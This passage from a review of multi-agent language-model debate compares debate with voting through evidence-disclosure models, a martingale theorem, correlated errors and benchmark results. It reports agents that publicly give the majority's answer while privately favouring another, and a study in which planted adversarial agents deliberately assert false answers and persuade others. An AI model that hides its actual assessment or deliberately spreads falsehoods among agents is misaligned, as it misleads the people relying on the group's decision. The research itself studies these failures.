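- Any evidence that is public from the start is balanced, or at least one agent doesn't share the opinion it favours.

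In the *parallel* protocol, all the dissenters can disclose an item before anyone reconsiders. The guarantee then requires balanced public evidence at the start and no more than four agents whose private evidence leans one way. Agents whose remaining private evidence is balanced must also stay silent. Without these limits, the public evidence can swing so far in one direction that the group gets stuck on the wrong answer. A group that violates these conditions may still decide well, but this is not guaranteed.

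Chingoma and Haret compare similar protocols in *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (2023). When dissenters disclose everything at once, the better of two options always wins if it starts behind, provided that no two agents hold the same item and the group holds every item. This matches the advantage of starting behind in Bauer and Haret's simulations. If the better option starts ahead, it can lose. To be sure of winning however the evidence is distributed, it may need its rival's number of items multiplied by the number of agents. With ten agents and 30 items for the rival, that is 300 items. In simulations where both sides' evidence was spread in similar ways, about 90 were enough for near-perfect results. The better option did worse when a few agents held most of the evidence for its rival.

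One of their turn-taking protocols avoids the problem. Agents disclose one item per turn, and only for an option that isn't already ahead in a running tally of nominations, so the public evidence for the two sides never differs by more than one item. If the group settles on B, no agent has private evidence that would tip the balance to A. Because the public evidence is almost even, B must have at least as much evidence as A in total, so A can't have been the better option. The proof requires agents to object even when they rate the options equally. It doesn't extend to three options, the number in the evacuation task.

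In all three models, honest agents can lead a group to the wrong answer when one side discloses a lot of evidence while the other stays silent. Small, alternating disclosures are safer. But the guarantees in the two earlier papers assume that no two agents hold the same item of evidence, and language models that have read the same documents violate that assumption from the start.

### Stopping after the reversal

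The smallest example of a reversal and recovery comes from Chingoma and Haret. Agent 1 holds one item for A, agent 2 holds two other items for A, and agent 3 holds both items for B. A wins the first vote by two to one. Agent 3 then discloses its two items, so agent 1 switches to B and agent 2 becomes undecided. B would win if the group stopped after this round. If undecided agents also disclose evidence, agent 2 now discloses its two items, so agent 1 returns to A, the other two are undecided, and A wins.

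Bauer and Haret make a similar point about online reviews. On Google Maps, a business can reply to a review but customers can't answer the reply, so the discussion stops after one round and relevant information may never come out. The same reasoning should apply to multi-agent debates with a small, fixed number of rounds, although this is an inference, since the models weren't built to describe language models. In the 60–40 case with *k* between 41 and 63, a large group is right if it votes without talking, wrong if it stops after one round and right if it stops after two, so an experimenter who tested only one round would conclude that debate makes large groups less accurate.

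More rounds do not always fix the error, because a group in which each agent drew 39 items or fewer stays wrong however long it talks. Stopping as soon as everyone agrees is also unsafe, since the three agents in the first example ended up agreeing on the wrong answer. Asking agents for their undisclosed evidence on both sides before the final vote would be safer, whichever side is ahead. Judged debate does part of this by giving each side an advocate who has to speak even when winning, and experiments with a judge can test whether that is enough.

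The right number of rounds also depends on how much agents can say in each. A dissenter with four items of evidence can disclose them all in one of Bauer and Haret's rounds, but would need four rounds if it could share only one item per round.

### What language models may do differently

An experiment in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to these models. It tested nine language models, from the older GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.8 Flash, in August and September 2026. Five agents running the same model chose between two job candidates by counting equally weighted findings. In each of three rounds, an agent could share at most one private finding.

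Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to share findings that supported their own answer, much as the theory assumes. But the theory also assumes that every dissenter speaks up, and here agents often gave the majority's answer after privately favouring the other one. Where agents did this more often, discussion improved accuracy less. In the reasoning models, the private answer had usually moved to the majority's side too, so agents were not always concealing disagreement. Either way, the recovery in Bauer and Haret's theorem requires the remaining supporters of A to argue for it after the majority has turned against them.

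Evidence in these models is also always genuine. An item may point the wrong way, but agents never invent one, and repeating an item has no effect. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents discussed factual questions while one or three of them kept asserting a plausible false answer. Across six language models, 0.6% of the other agents ended up with the false answer when there was no adversary, 44.8% when there was one, and 60.5% when there were three. The adversaries gave the false answer deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary debaters make things up. But they show that a repeated false claim can persuade agents, which cannot happen in a model where agents count only distinct, genuine items.

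The assumption of perfect absorption is also doubtful. It implies that an agent gives each item the same weight no matter how many others hold it. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave four language models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two from DeepSeek's V4 series) a list of facts from a group discussion, each labelled with the agents who held it. The models gave extra weight to facts attributed to many agents. On hidden profiles, removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

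Finally, agents in the theory never forget. Imel and colleagues imposed forgetting by cutting the record of a discussion to fit a length limit before a model made the final decision. Accuracy depended on the balance of the evidence that remained. In Bauer and Haret's 60–40 case, an agent with 41 items for A and 40 for B is one of the agents that can bring the group back to A. If it forgets one item for A, it becomes undecided and, under their rule, discloses nothing.

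## The case for voting: debate that leaves accuracy unchanged on average

The models in the last two sections are based on counts of items of evidence. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) count answers instead. They treat multi-agent debate as a discussion followed by a vote, and conclude that the vote accounts for most of the improvement over a single agent. If so, a developer could get most of that improvement by putting a question to a model five times and taking the most common answer. This would also take much less computation, because five agents that debate for two rounds write fifteen answers instead of five, and have to read one another's answers before writing the last ten.

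### A belief made of counts

In this model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which work like counts of past observations. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution* (a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one) whose parameters are those numbers, then draws an answer using those probabilities. The first draw represents a language model's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness with which it generates text.

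The probability of each answer, averaged over the first draw, is its count divided by the total count. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one is right with probability 0.6. An agent with counts of 30 and 20 is just as accurate but harder to sway.

In each round, an agent reads its *neighbours'* latest answers and adds one to an answer's count for every neighbour that gave it. This is the correct Bayesian update if the answers are independent draws from the distribution the agent is trying to learn. But that distribution describes what agents tend to answer, which may be wrong.

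Suppose an agent's counts add up to *S*, and its belief in the right answer, as a share of that total, is *p*. It reads *n* neighbours whose average belief in the right answer is *q*. The agent already has a count of *Sp* for the right answer, and it expects *nq* of the neighbours to give that answer. Its expected belief after the update is

E(new *p*) = (*Sp* + *nq*) / (*S* + *n*)

This is a weighted average of the agent's own belief and its neighbours' average belief. If *q* = *p*, the weighted average is also *p*, so on average the agent is no more likely to be right after the round than before. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever its neighbours' average belief equals its own.

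Take the agent with counts of 3 and 2, and give it four peers that are each right with probability 0.6. It expects 2.4 right answers and 1.6 wrong ones, so its expected counts are 5.4 and 3.6, and its expected belief is 5.4/9, or 0.6 again. (Choi and colleagues also have the agent count its own last answer. That makes five observations, and the result is 6/10.)

### More agreement without more accuracy

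The average stays the same, but a single debate rarely does.

| Peers that answer correctly | Probability | Agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.78 |

The belief falls slightly more often than it rises, but the rises are larger on average, so the two cancel out. Choi and colleagues compare this process to Pólya's urn, a classic example in probability. Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Early draws matter most because each added ball changes the mix less as the urn fills. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that differs between runs. Some debates likewise settle on a strong belief in the right answer and others on a weak one.

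Agents also agree more as the debate goes on. If five agents all start with counts of 3 and 2 and read everyone's answers, any two of them give the same answer 52% of the time before the debate, 54% after one round and about 58% in the long run. An observer might mistake this for progress, but each agent is still right 60% of the time on average.

Debate makes the final vote slightly less reliable in this example. Five agents with a belief of 0.6 produce a correct majority 68% of the time without debate, but 67% of the time after one round. The agents then share a belief that is either higher or lower than before, and a lower belief reduces the vote's accuracy more than a higher one increases it.

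The theorem's condition holds when identical agents all read one another, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers, so their beliefs never differ. The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others. Suppose three agents stand in a line, and each counts its own answer and those of the agents next to it. Each starts with one count for the right answer and one for the wrong one. If only the first answers correctly, their beliefs become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three agents, whose average belief is 0.38, so its expected belief falls slightly in the next round. The third agent's expected belief rises. When the condition fails in this way, agents are pulled towards their neighbours' beliefs, which are not necessarily closer to the truth.

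Choi and colleagues prove that when independent agents with the same belief vote, the probability that the vote is correct approaches one as the group grows. The right answer must be the most probable one, but its probability can be well below one half. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points over the runner-up, the guarantee applies only to groups of more than 400 agents.

### Debate against voting on benchmarks

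Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents running Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, small open models from 2024. The seven question sets covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. The table gives average accuracy across all seven. In the debates shown, each agent read all the others' answers, and the group voted at the end.

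| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting scored higher than debate with both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. But Qwen's result depends on the two mathematical sets. On arithmetic, voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%, while on the five multiple-choice sets debate was slightly ahead, at 70.3% to 69.1%. Llama's voting lead held on those five sets, at 66.1% to 64.7%. Each set had between 126 and 300 questions, so these small gaps could be chance. In smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, this form of debate came within two percentage points of voting.

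Some of the earlier evidence for debate may be an artefact of how researchers extracted answers. On the school mathematics problems, with an extraction method from earlier work, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

Agents also abandon correct answers during debate. In another test, Choi and colleagues locked an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and Qwen averaged 82.9% after five rounds, well above voting. Locking correct answers is impossible in practice because it requires knowing which answers are correct. Two practical substitutes rely on the majority's answer instead. In one, agents keep an answer that matches the majority, and in the other they adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither averaged more than a plain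 vote.

The evidence for the martingale is weaker than the evidence for voting. Choi and colleagues show that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over five rounds on most sets, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. In a more direct test on formal logic, they ran the next round five times from the same starting point, and average accuracy moved by at most 2.3 points.

But average accuracy would also stay flat if agents never changed their answers, or if they improved on easy questions and got worse on hard ones. The figures also start at round 1, which in Choi and colleagues' notation comes after the first exchange. By then, Qwen agents averaged 54% on arithmetic and 77% on school mathematics, compared with 81% and 87% for an agent working alone. If the numbering is consistent, the first exchange substantially lowered accuracy on these sets, which is inconsistent with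 a martingale. That would strengthen the practical case for voting but weaken the theorem as an explanation of it.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, published in the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines included *chain of thought*, in which a single model writes out its reasoning, and *self-consistency*, a form of voting that samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. With GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency beat all five debate frameworks on five of the seven benchmarks that have results for it, and with Llama it did so on four.

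The other two benchmarks test programming, where there is no simple way to count votes. With GPT-4o-mini, a framework called AgentVerse scored 85.4% on one of them, compared with 78.0% for chain of thought. On the other, chain of thought beat every debate framework.

Some frameworks corrected about as many wrong answers as self-consistency did but changed more right answers to wrong ones. Some failures were not caused by debate itself. AgentVerse scored 13% on one general-knowledge benchmark with Llama, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results with that model to its strict formatting rules, because a reply in the wrong format ends the debate.

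A more recent test, *SLMJury* (2026), used small models to grade answers. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best panel of three voting judges hardly improved on that, at 89.61%, because the best judges made mostly the same mistakes. Every debate arrangement scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its own strongest member.

### How debate could beat a vote

In Choi and colleagues' model, every answer an agent reads adds exactly one count, so a careful proof has no more effect than a guess. Several replies accept the theorem but change this update so that right answers have more influence than wrong ones.

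*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of equal weights. Its agents state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer, and others take it into account. If right answers add 0.8 of a count and wrong ones add only 0.4, the expected belief of the earlier agent with counts of 3 and 2 rises from 0.60 to about 0.65. If the wrong answers come with the higher confidence, it falls to about 0.55. Weighting by confidence therefore helps only when confidence tracks correctness, and language models are often overconfident. Zhu and colleagues train their agents to report confidence accurately and to use other agents' reports, and they report better results than ordinary debate or voting on six benchmarks.

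They also propose starting the debate with a more varied set of answers, chosen from a larger pool. This changes only the martingale's starting point. Their proof that more variety helps assumes that debates with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed, which does not always hold. Suppose a pool of ten answers contains six copies of the right one and four different wrong ones. A vote on all ten would pick the right answer, but the most varied group of five contains one right answer and four wrong ones.

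*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the condition about neighbours' average belief but drops the assumption that only neighbours' answers change an agent's mind. Each agent also judges the arguments it reads and adds a *private critique*, a fixed amount of extra belief that it divides among the answers. In the running example, suppose the critique is worth one count, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer on average. The agent's expected belief in the right answer becomes (3 + 0.8 + 2.4)/10, or 0.62. The critique helps because it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief of 0.6 does. If it gave the right answer only 0.5 of a count, the expected belief would fall to 0.59.

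The gains shrink over time, because each new critique is a smaller share of the accumulated counts. Agents also read increasingly similar text, so their answers become more correlated and the final vote adds less. In Liu and colleagues' bound on voting errors, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent agents. This would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

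Liu and colleagues train models to produce better critiques by showing them two of their own conflicting solutions and rewarding a correct final answer. They report that this training improved debate on mathematics problems for three Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. The training also made the models more accurate on their own, so the improvement does not by itself show that debate beats a vote among the same trained models.

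### Right answers that the majority misses

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, drop the assumption that discussion treats right and wrong answers alike. In their account, debate beats voting only if somebody proposes the right answer and the group can recognise it when it is not the most popular. They break down the gain over a vote as follows:

gain = minority answers rescued + right answers that nobody proposed at first − right majorities overturned

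Each term is a share of all questions. If at least one agent is right on 84% of questions and the majority is right on 72%, debate can gain at most 12 percentage points of accuracy by adopting correct minority answers. It loses one point for every 1% of questions on which it overturns a correct majority.

One of their tests, with four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, produced roughly these numbers. Initially, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of questions and the majority on 72.3%. After five rounds, the majority was right on 76.3%, a gain of four points. The share of questions on which at least one agent was right had fallen to the same figure, so no correct minority answers remained.

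Zhao and colleagues also compared a vote among twenty sampled answers with the majority answer of four agents after three rounds of debate, giving both methods the same budget. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. About 2.5 points of Qwen3-4B's 3.2-point advantage came from one set of sixty questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%, so the advantage may not be general. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained nothing from debate, as the martingale would predict.

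A further control suggests that the discussion itself helped. Some of the debates ended with a judging step after the vote. Applying this step to the initial answers raised average accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, but average accuracy reached 78.5% when the step followed three rounds of debate.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) also favor multi-agent methods in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. But they tested mixture-of-agents (layers of models that build on earlier outputs) as well as debate, so their conclusion may not apply to debate in particular. There appear to be no published comparisons of debate and voting on the leading models of late 2026.

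### A theorem in which debate wins

Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a vote, the opposite of Choi and colleagues' result. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents both theorems side by side. In Hu and colleagues' model, a hidden *concept* determines how an agent responds, much as a student's answer depends on which method they think a problem calls for. Reading other agents' responses changes how probable each concept seems. The important difference is that a response can be strong or weak evidence, whereas in Choi and colleagues' model every answer counts the same.

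Suppose an agent gives the true concept a probability of 40% and a false one 60%, so the odds of the true concept are 2 to 3. It reads one response that is nine times as likely under the true concept and two that are each twice as likely under the false one. The odds become (2/3) × 9 × (1/2) × (1/2), or 3 to 2, and the agent now favours the true concept. A vote among the three responses would favour the false concept, two to one.

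The theorem requires at least one such "correct seed", an initial response that fits the true concept better than any other. It also requires that responses depend only on the concept once the concept is known, and it has further conditions that Yoa and colleagues describe as mild. Copies of one model may violate the second requirement. If two copies make the same mistake for the same reason, the second response is not new evidence, but the formula multiplies it in as though it were. A single response that strongly supports a false concept would also pull the agent toward that concept.

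One step towards the theorem shows that expected accuracy in the next round is higher when the group has a correct seed than when it has none, but this does not mean that accuracy rises from one round to the next.

Yoa and colleagues consider the two theorems compatible. On their reading, debate leaves accuracy unchanged on average when the agents are similar and all influence one another equally, but it can help when one agent has a clearly better response. They therefore have one leading agent answer first and consult others only when it is uncertain. Their proof that this improves accuracy assumes that a correct seed raises the leader's accuracy and that consulting agents without one does no harm, so it can't show whether real agents would follow good advice and ignore bad advice.

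### No private evidence to pool

None of these results for voting tests what happens when agents know different things. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes the martingale result as applying to agents that receive identical inputs, and proposes giving agents different information. Every agent in Choi and colleagues' benchmark tests also saw the whole question. Zhang and colleagues add that debate is unnecessary for most questions in existing benchmarks because each requires only a single piece of knowledge.

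In the evacuation task, an agent in Choi and colleagues' model could learn that three others favour East Town, and would add three to that answer's count, but it could not learn that a fire blocks the road. The martingale theorem describes a discussion in which nobody has such facts to pass on, so it doesn't contradict Dietrich and Spiekermann, for whom deliberation consists of sharing them.

The theorem about voting also doesn't help with a hidden profile, because it requires the right answer to be the most probable one. Suppose each of five agents has a count of 1 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so a vote is right about 6% of the time, as in the first section. After one round of exchanging answers, each agent's expected belief in the right answer is still 0.2, and a vote is right about 8% of the time.

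## The case against debate: shared errors that discussion amplifies

In Choi and colleagues' model, debate leaves accuracy unchanged on average. Critics expect debate to do harm when the agents are too alike. If several agents make the same mistake, seeing it in the others' answers makes each more confident in it, and the whole group agrees on a wrong answer.

Three processes can contribute to errors in debate. Agents can share a mistake before the discussion starts, treat repetition of one argument as new evidence, or abandon a right answer. Shared initial mistakes also affect a vote without discussion, so debate isn't responsible for all of the errors.

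### Mistakes that models share before they talk

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions. The researchers measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly.

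On HELM the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company (by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face), shared a base architecture (by about 8 points on Hugging Face), or were similar in size.

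The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be partly because good models fail mainly on questions with one very plausible wrong option. Whatever the reason, a developer who assembles a debate from the best available models should not expect their errors to be independent.

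Statisticians express the cost of correlated votes as an *effective number* of independent voters. Suppose each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, and any two voters' results have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the average of the votes combines *n* variances of *p*(1 − *p*) with *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rp*(1 − *p*), which gives it a variance of

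*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Independent voters would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number, so the correlated group is equivalent to

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Five voters whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore count for 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more voters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 1.7. (Kim and colleagues' 60% is not an *r* of 0.6. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas *r* covers all questions and ignores which wrong answer a model gave.)

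In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The models never talked to one another, so discussion did not cause the shortfall.

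Other tests have produced similar results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, so together they were worth 1.6 independent evaluations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

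The effective number measures how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the difference with voters who sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise decide independently. If they copy with probability 0.6 and each is right 60% of the time, *r* is 0.6. The majority of five voters is right 63% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right 76% of the time, because it is almost always right when the voters decide independently.

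Majority voting does worse when voters share misconceptions. Suppose each voter is right 91% of the time on six questions out of ten, and 13.5% of the time on the four that mislead everyone. Average accuracy is again 60% and *r* is again 0.6, but the majority is right only about 60% of the time, however many voters there are, because it nearly always gets the four misleading questions wrong.

### A theory of echo chambers

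Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, give the main theoretical argument that discussion makes such errors worse. Like Hu and colleagues a year later, they assume that an agent infers a hidden concept from what it reads and bases its answer on that concept. In one of their examples, models asked about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" correctly connect it with West Virginia, but then confuse West Virginia with Virginia and all give the same wrong answer.

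Let *x* be the question, θ a concept, and *z*₁ to *z*ₙ the responses from the previous round. The probability that an agent next gives response *z* is proportional to

Σ P(*z* | θ) P(*x* | θ) P(θ) × P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ)

where the sum runs over all concepts. Without the factors for the other responses, this would be the agent's answer when it works alone. Each response it reads multiplies the weight of the concepts that fit that response.

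If an agent favours the true concept over a false one by 3 to 1, three responses that are each twice as likely under the false concept lower the odds to 3 to 8, so the agent switches to the false concept. This happens even if all three responses come from copies of one model making the same mistake.

As in Hu and colleagues' theorem, responses depend only on the concept once it is known, so one agent's proof can affect another agent's answer only by changing which concept the second agent has in mind. Estornell and Liu derive three main results from this framework.

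- **Identical agents stop changing their minds.** If all the agents are copies of one model, the probability that the most likely concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches one as the group grows. With many responses to read, a single concept dominates, and the next round's responses all express it.
- **Similar responses drown out everything else.** As the number of responses expressing one concept grows, that concept alone determines the next response, whatever the other responses or the question would suggest.
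- **Shared misconceptions reduce accuracy.** An agent has a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that come from the true concept, some false concept seems to it a better explanation. The more agents share the same misconception, the lower their expected accuracy at the end of the debate.

The first two results apply to very large groups, and a group that starts with the right concept would be just as hard to persuade as one that starts with a wrong concept. The third compares debates with more and fewer misled agents, but it doesn't compare debate with a vote. A silent vote also becomes less accurate as more voters share a misconception, so the theorem does not show that discussion further reduces accuracy.

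Estornell and Liu's experiments do not settle this either. They used GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, models from 2022 to 2024 that are now mainly of historical interest. Agents were more likely to give an answer when more of the eleven responses they read contained it, as the theory predicts. On three of the four benchmarks, debate also helped less when the initial responses were more alike. But six copies of a model were more accurate after ten rounds of debate than a single copy in 15 of 16 comparisons. The main results do not include a vote among the six copies, so they do not show whether debate is more accurate than voting.

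### Three interventions

To counteract the echo chamber, Estornell and Liu edit the responses that agents read between rounds. *Quality pruning* keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question. *Diversity pruning* keeps the responses that differ most from one another, so that agents read fewer versions of the same mistake. In *misconception refutation*, a model lists the errors in a response and corrects them with as few changes as possible. The table shows the accuracy of six GPT-3.5 agents on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), high-school subjects (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and arithmetic (MathQ).

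| Method | BoolQ | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MathQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80% | 73% | 61% | 53% |
| Ordinary debate | 84% | 74% | 63% | 88% |
| Debate with all three interventions | 85% | 79% | 69% | 93% |
| Refutation only | 83% | 75% | 65% | 92% |
| Diversity pruning only | 84% | 72% | 58% | 85% |
| Quality pruning only | 84% | 73% | 62% | 86% |

The combination did best on all four sets, but diversity pruning alone lowered accuracy on three of them. With Mistral, accuracy on MMLU fell from 65% to 58%. Removing repeated answers also removes correct ones, and the most unusual response is sometimes a bad one. Quality pruning alone did slightly worse than ordinary debate on three sets, even though Estornell and Liu prove that it should help. Their proof concerns distances between distributions over concepts, which nobody can compute, so in practice they compared numerical representations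 of the texts, which are a poor guide to whether a piece of arithmetic is correct.

Refutation is the only intervention that, used alone, improved on ordinary debate on most of the sets. It works more by adding a separate check for mistakes than by changing how agents weigh one another's answers, and it requires extra calls to the model. A later proposal, *Remember and Reweight* (2026), gives agents a memory of past debates and weights answers by confidence, which gives a correct agent more reason to hold out against a wrong majority.

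### Bias reinforcement in games of Nim

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement in games where mathematics determines the best move. An earlier version, *When Debate Fails*, appeared at an ICLR workshop. The paper's benchmark, MetaNIM Arena, consists of five games related to Nim, in which players take turns removing objects. The analysis of debate uses Fibonacci Nim, where a player may take at most twice as many objects as the opponent just took.

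Oh and colleagues sampled 20 responses to a position to estimate how likely a model was to choose each move. They then ran three rounds of debate and estimated the probabilities again. Every move that started above 50% became more likely, whether or not it was the best one. Their explanation is that popular moves win arguments because they are popular. In their model, agents debate in pairs. If both favour a move, they keep it. If only one does, the move wins with probability *p*₀, its share before the debate began. A move with a current share of *p* therefore has a new share of

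*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*p*₀

A move that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 69% and then 74% over three rounds, and approaches 100% if the debate continues. A best move that starts at 40% falls to 26% over the same rounds. The martingale fails here because agents do more than respond in proportion to what they read. The formula matched the measured probabilities with an average error of −2.5%, although errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. It is exact only for two options; with three equally likely moves, the new shares add up to 78% instead of 100%.

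A silent vote amplifies an early lead in much the same way. After one round, the formula gives exactly the probability that a majority of three independent agents would choose the move, and the 74% after three rounds is close to the 73% for a majority of nine. The pattern that Oh and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that debate leads to worse group decisions than voting. But debate also changes the individual agents' beliefs, which a vote doesn't, so few agents still favour the other move afterwards.

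The proposed remedy has two stages. The model first restates the game and works out a general strategy, then writes a different prompt for each agent to use in the debate. The first stage alone raised the share of best moves from 40% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini and from 41% to 47% for GPT-4o. In full games against GPT-4o, the complete method had a win rate 19% higher than ordinary debate. There was less to fix on a set of common-sense questions, where ordinary debate did not lower GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4o scored 83.9% with a single agent, 84.3% with ordinary debate, 84.8% with a vote and 83.9% with the new method.

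### Repetition taken for new evidence

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, studied *persuasion bias*, people's failure to allow for repetition in the information they receive. Suppose Ann tells Bob, Carol and Dan that a bridge is unsafe, and Bob and Carol repeat it to Dan. If Dan treats the three warnings as independent, he gives Ann's observation three times its proper weight. A person's influence then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

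People do seem to make this mistake. The University of Michigan's *Popular opinion not always so popular* describes Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz's finding that an opinion repeated often enough by one person has nearly as much influence as the same opinion from several people.

Persuasion bias is a form of overcounting, and Estornell and Liu's formula includes it by multiplying in every response as though it were independent. Even when all agents read one another, so that none is better connected than the rest, repetition builds up across rounds. If two agents adopt a third agent's answer in one round, a fourth will read three matching answers in the next, all based on one agent's reasoning.

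Copied answers may be hard to recognise because each agent writes its own justification. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read the others' responses but before they had written any reasoning. When forced to answer immediately, Qwen3.5-9B gave the new answer it would later settle on in 65% of these cases, compared with 22% when agents changed their answers after rereading only their own work. Much of the reasoning in a debate may therefore justify an answer that the agent has already adopted from another agent, but the next reader sees what looks like a new argument.

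A single vote without discussion counts each voter's conclusion only once, so repetition cannot build up over rounds as it can in a debate. The vote can still overcount a source that many voters had from the start.

### When agents give up the right answer

Agents can also abandon a correct answer because others disagree. In *SLMJury*, when Qwen3-4B agents initially disagreed about how to grade an answer, incorrect reasoning from the others swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. Promising a reward for accuracy doesn't seem to prevent this. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found no significant reduction in changes from right to wrong when agents were told they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. In many cases such changes became more common.

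Debate makes the group's decision worse than an initial vote only when enough agents switch from right to wrong answers to overturn a correct majority. If two of three agents are wrong and convert the third, the group reaches the same decision that a vote would have. It loses the chance that the correct agent would persuade the other two, and the final tally no longer shows any dissent. Counting conversions therefore overstates the harm to accuracy.

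Correct majorities appear to be fairly stable. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority on logic puzzles ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time with every model tested. Wrong majorities were harder to correct, especially for weaker models. But agents in a minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one, so they did not simply adopt the majority's answer.

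Some evidence also suggests that a correct minority can win. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave some agents false information and compared debate with a vote among agents given the same information. When most agents were misinformed, debate did better than the vote. On one set of questions, a single correctly informed agent gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of three, while a single misinformed agent did only 25% to 28% of the damage of three. But with one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on ethical questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded others who would have outvoted it.

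Estornell and Liu's account would suggest the opposite for a misled majority. The source of the error may explain the difference. Agents that have merely read something false may still recognise a good argument against it, whereas a misconception from training also affects how they judge the argument.

### More unanimous errors at similar accuracy

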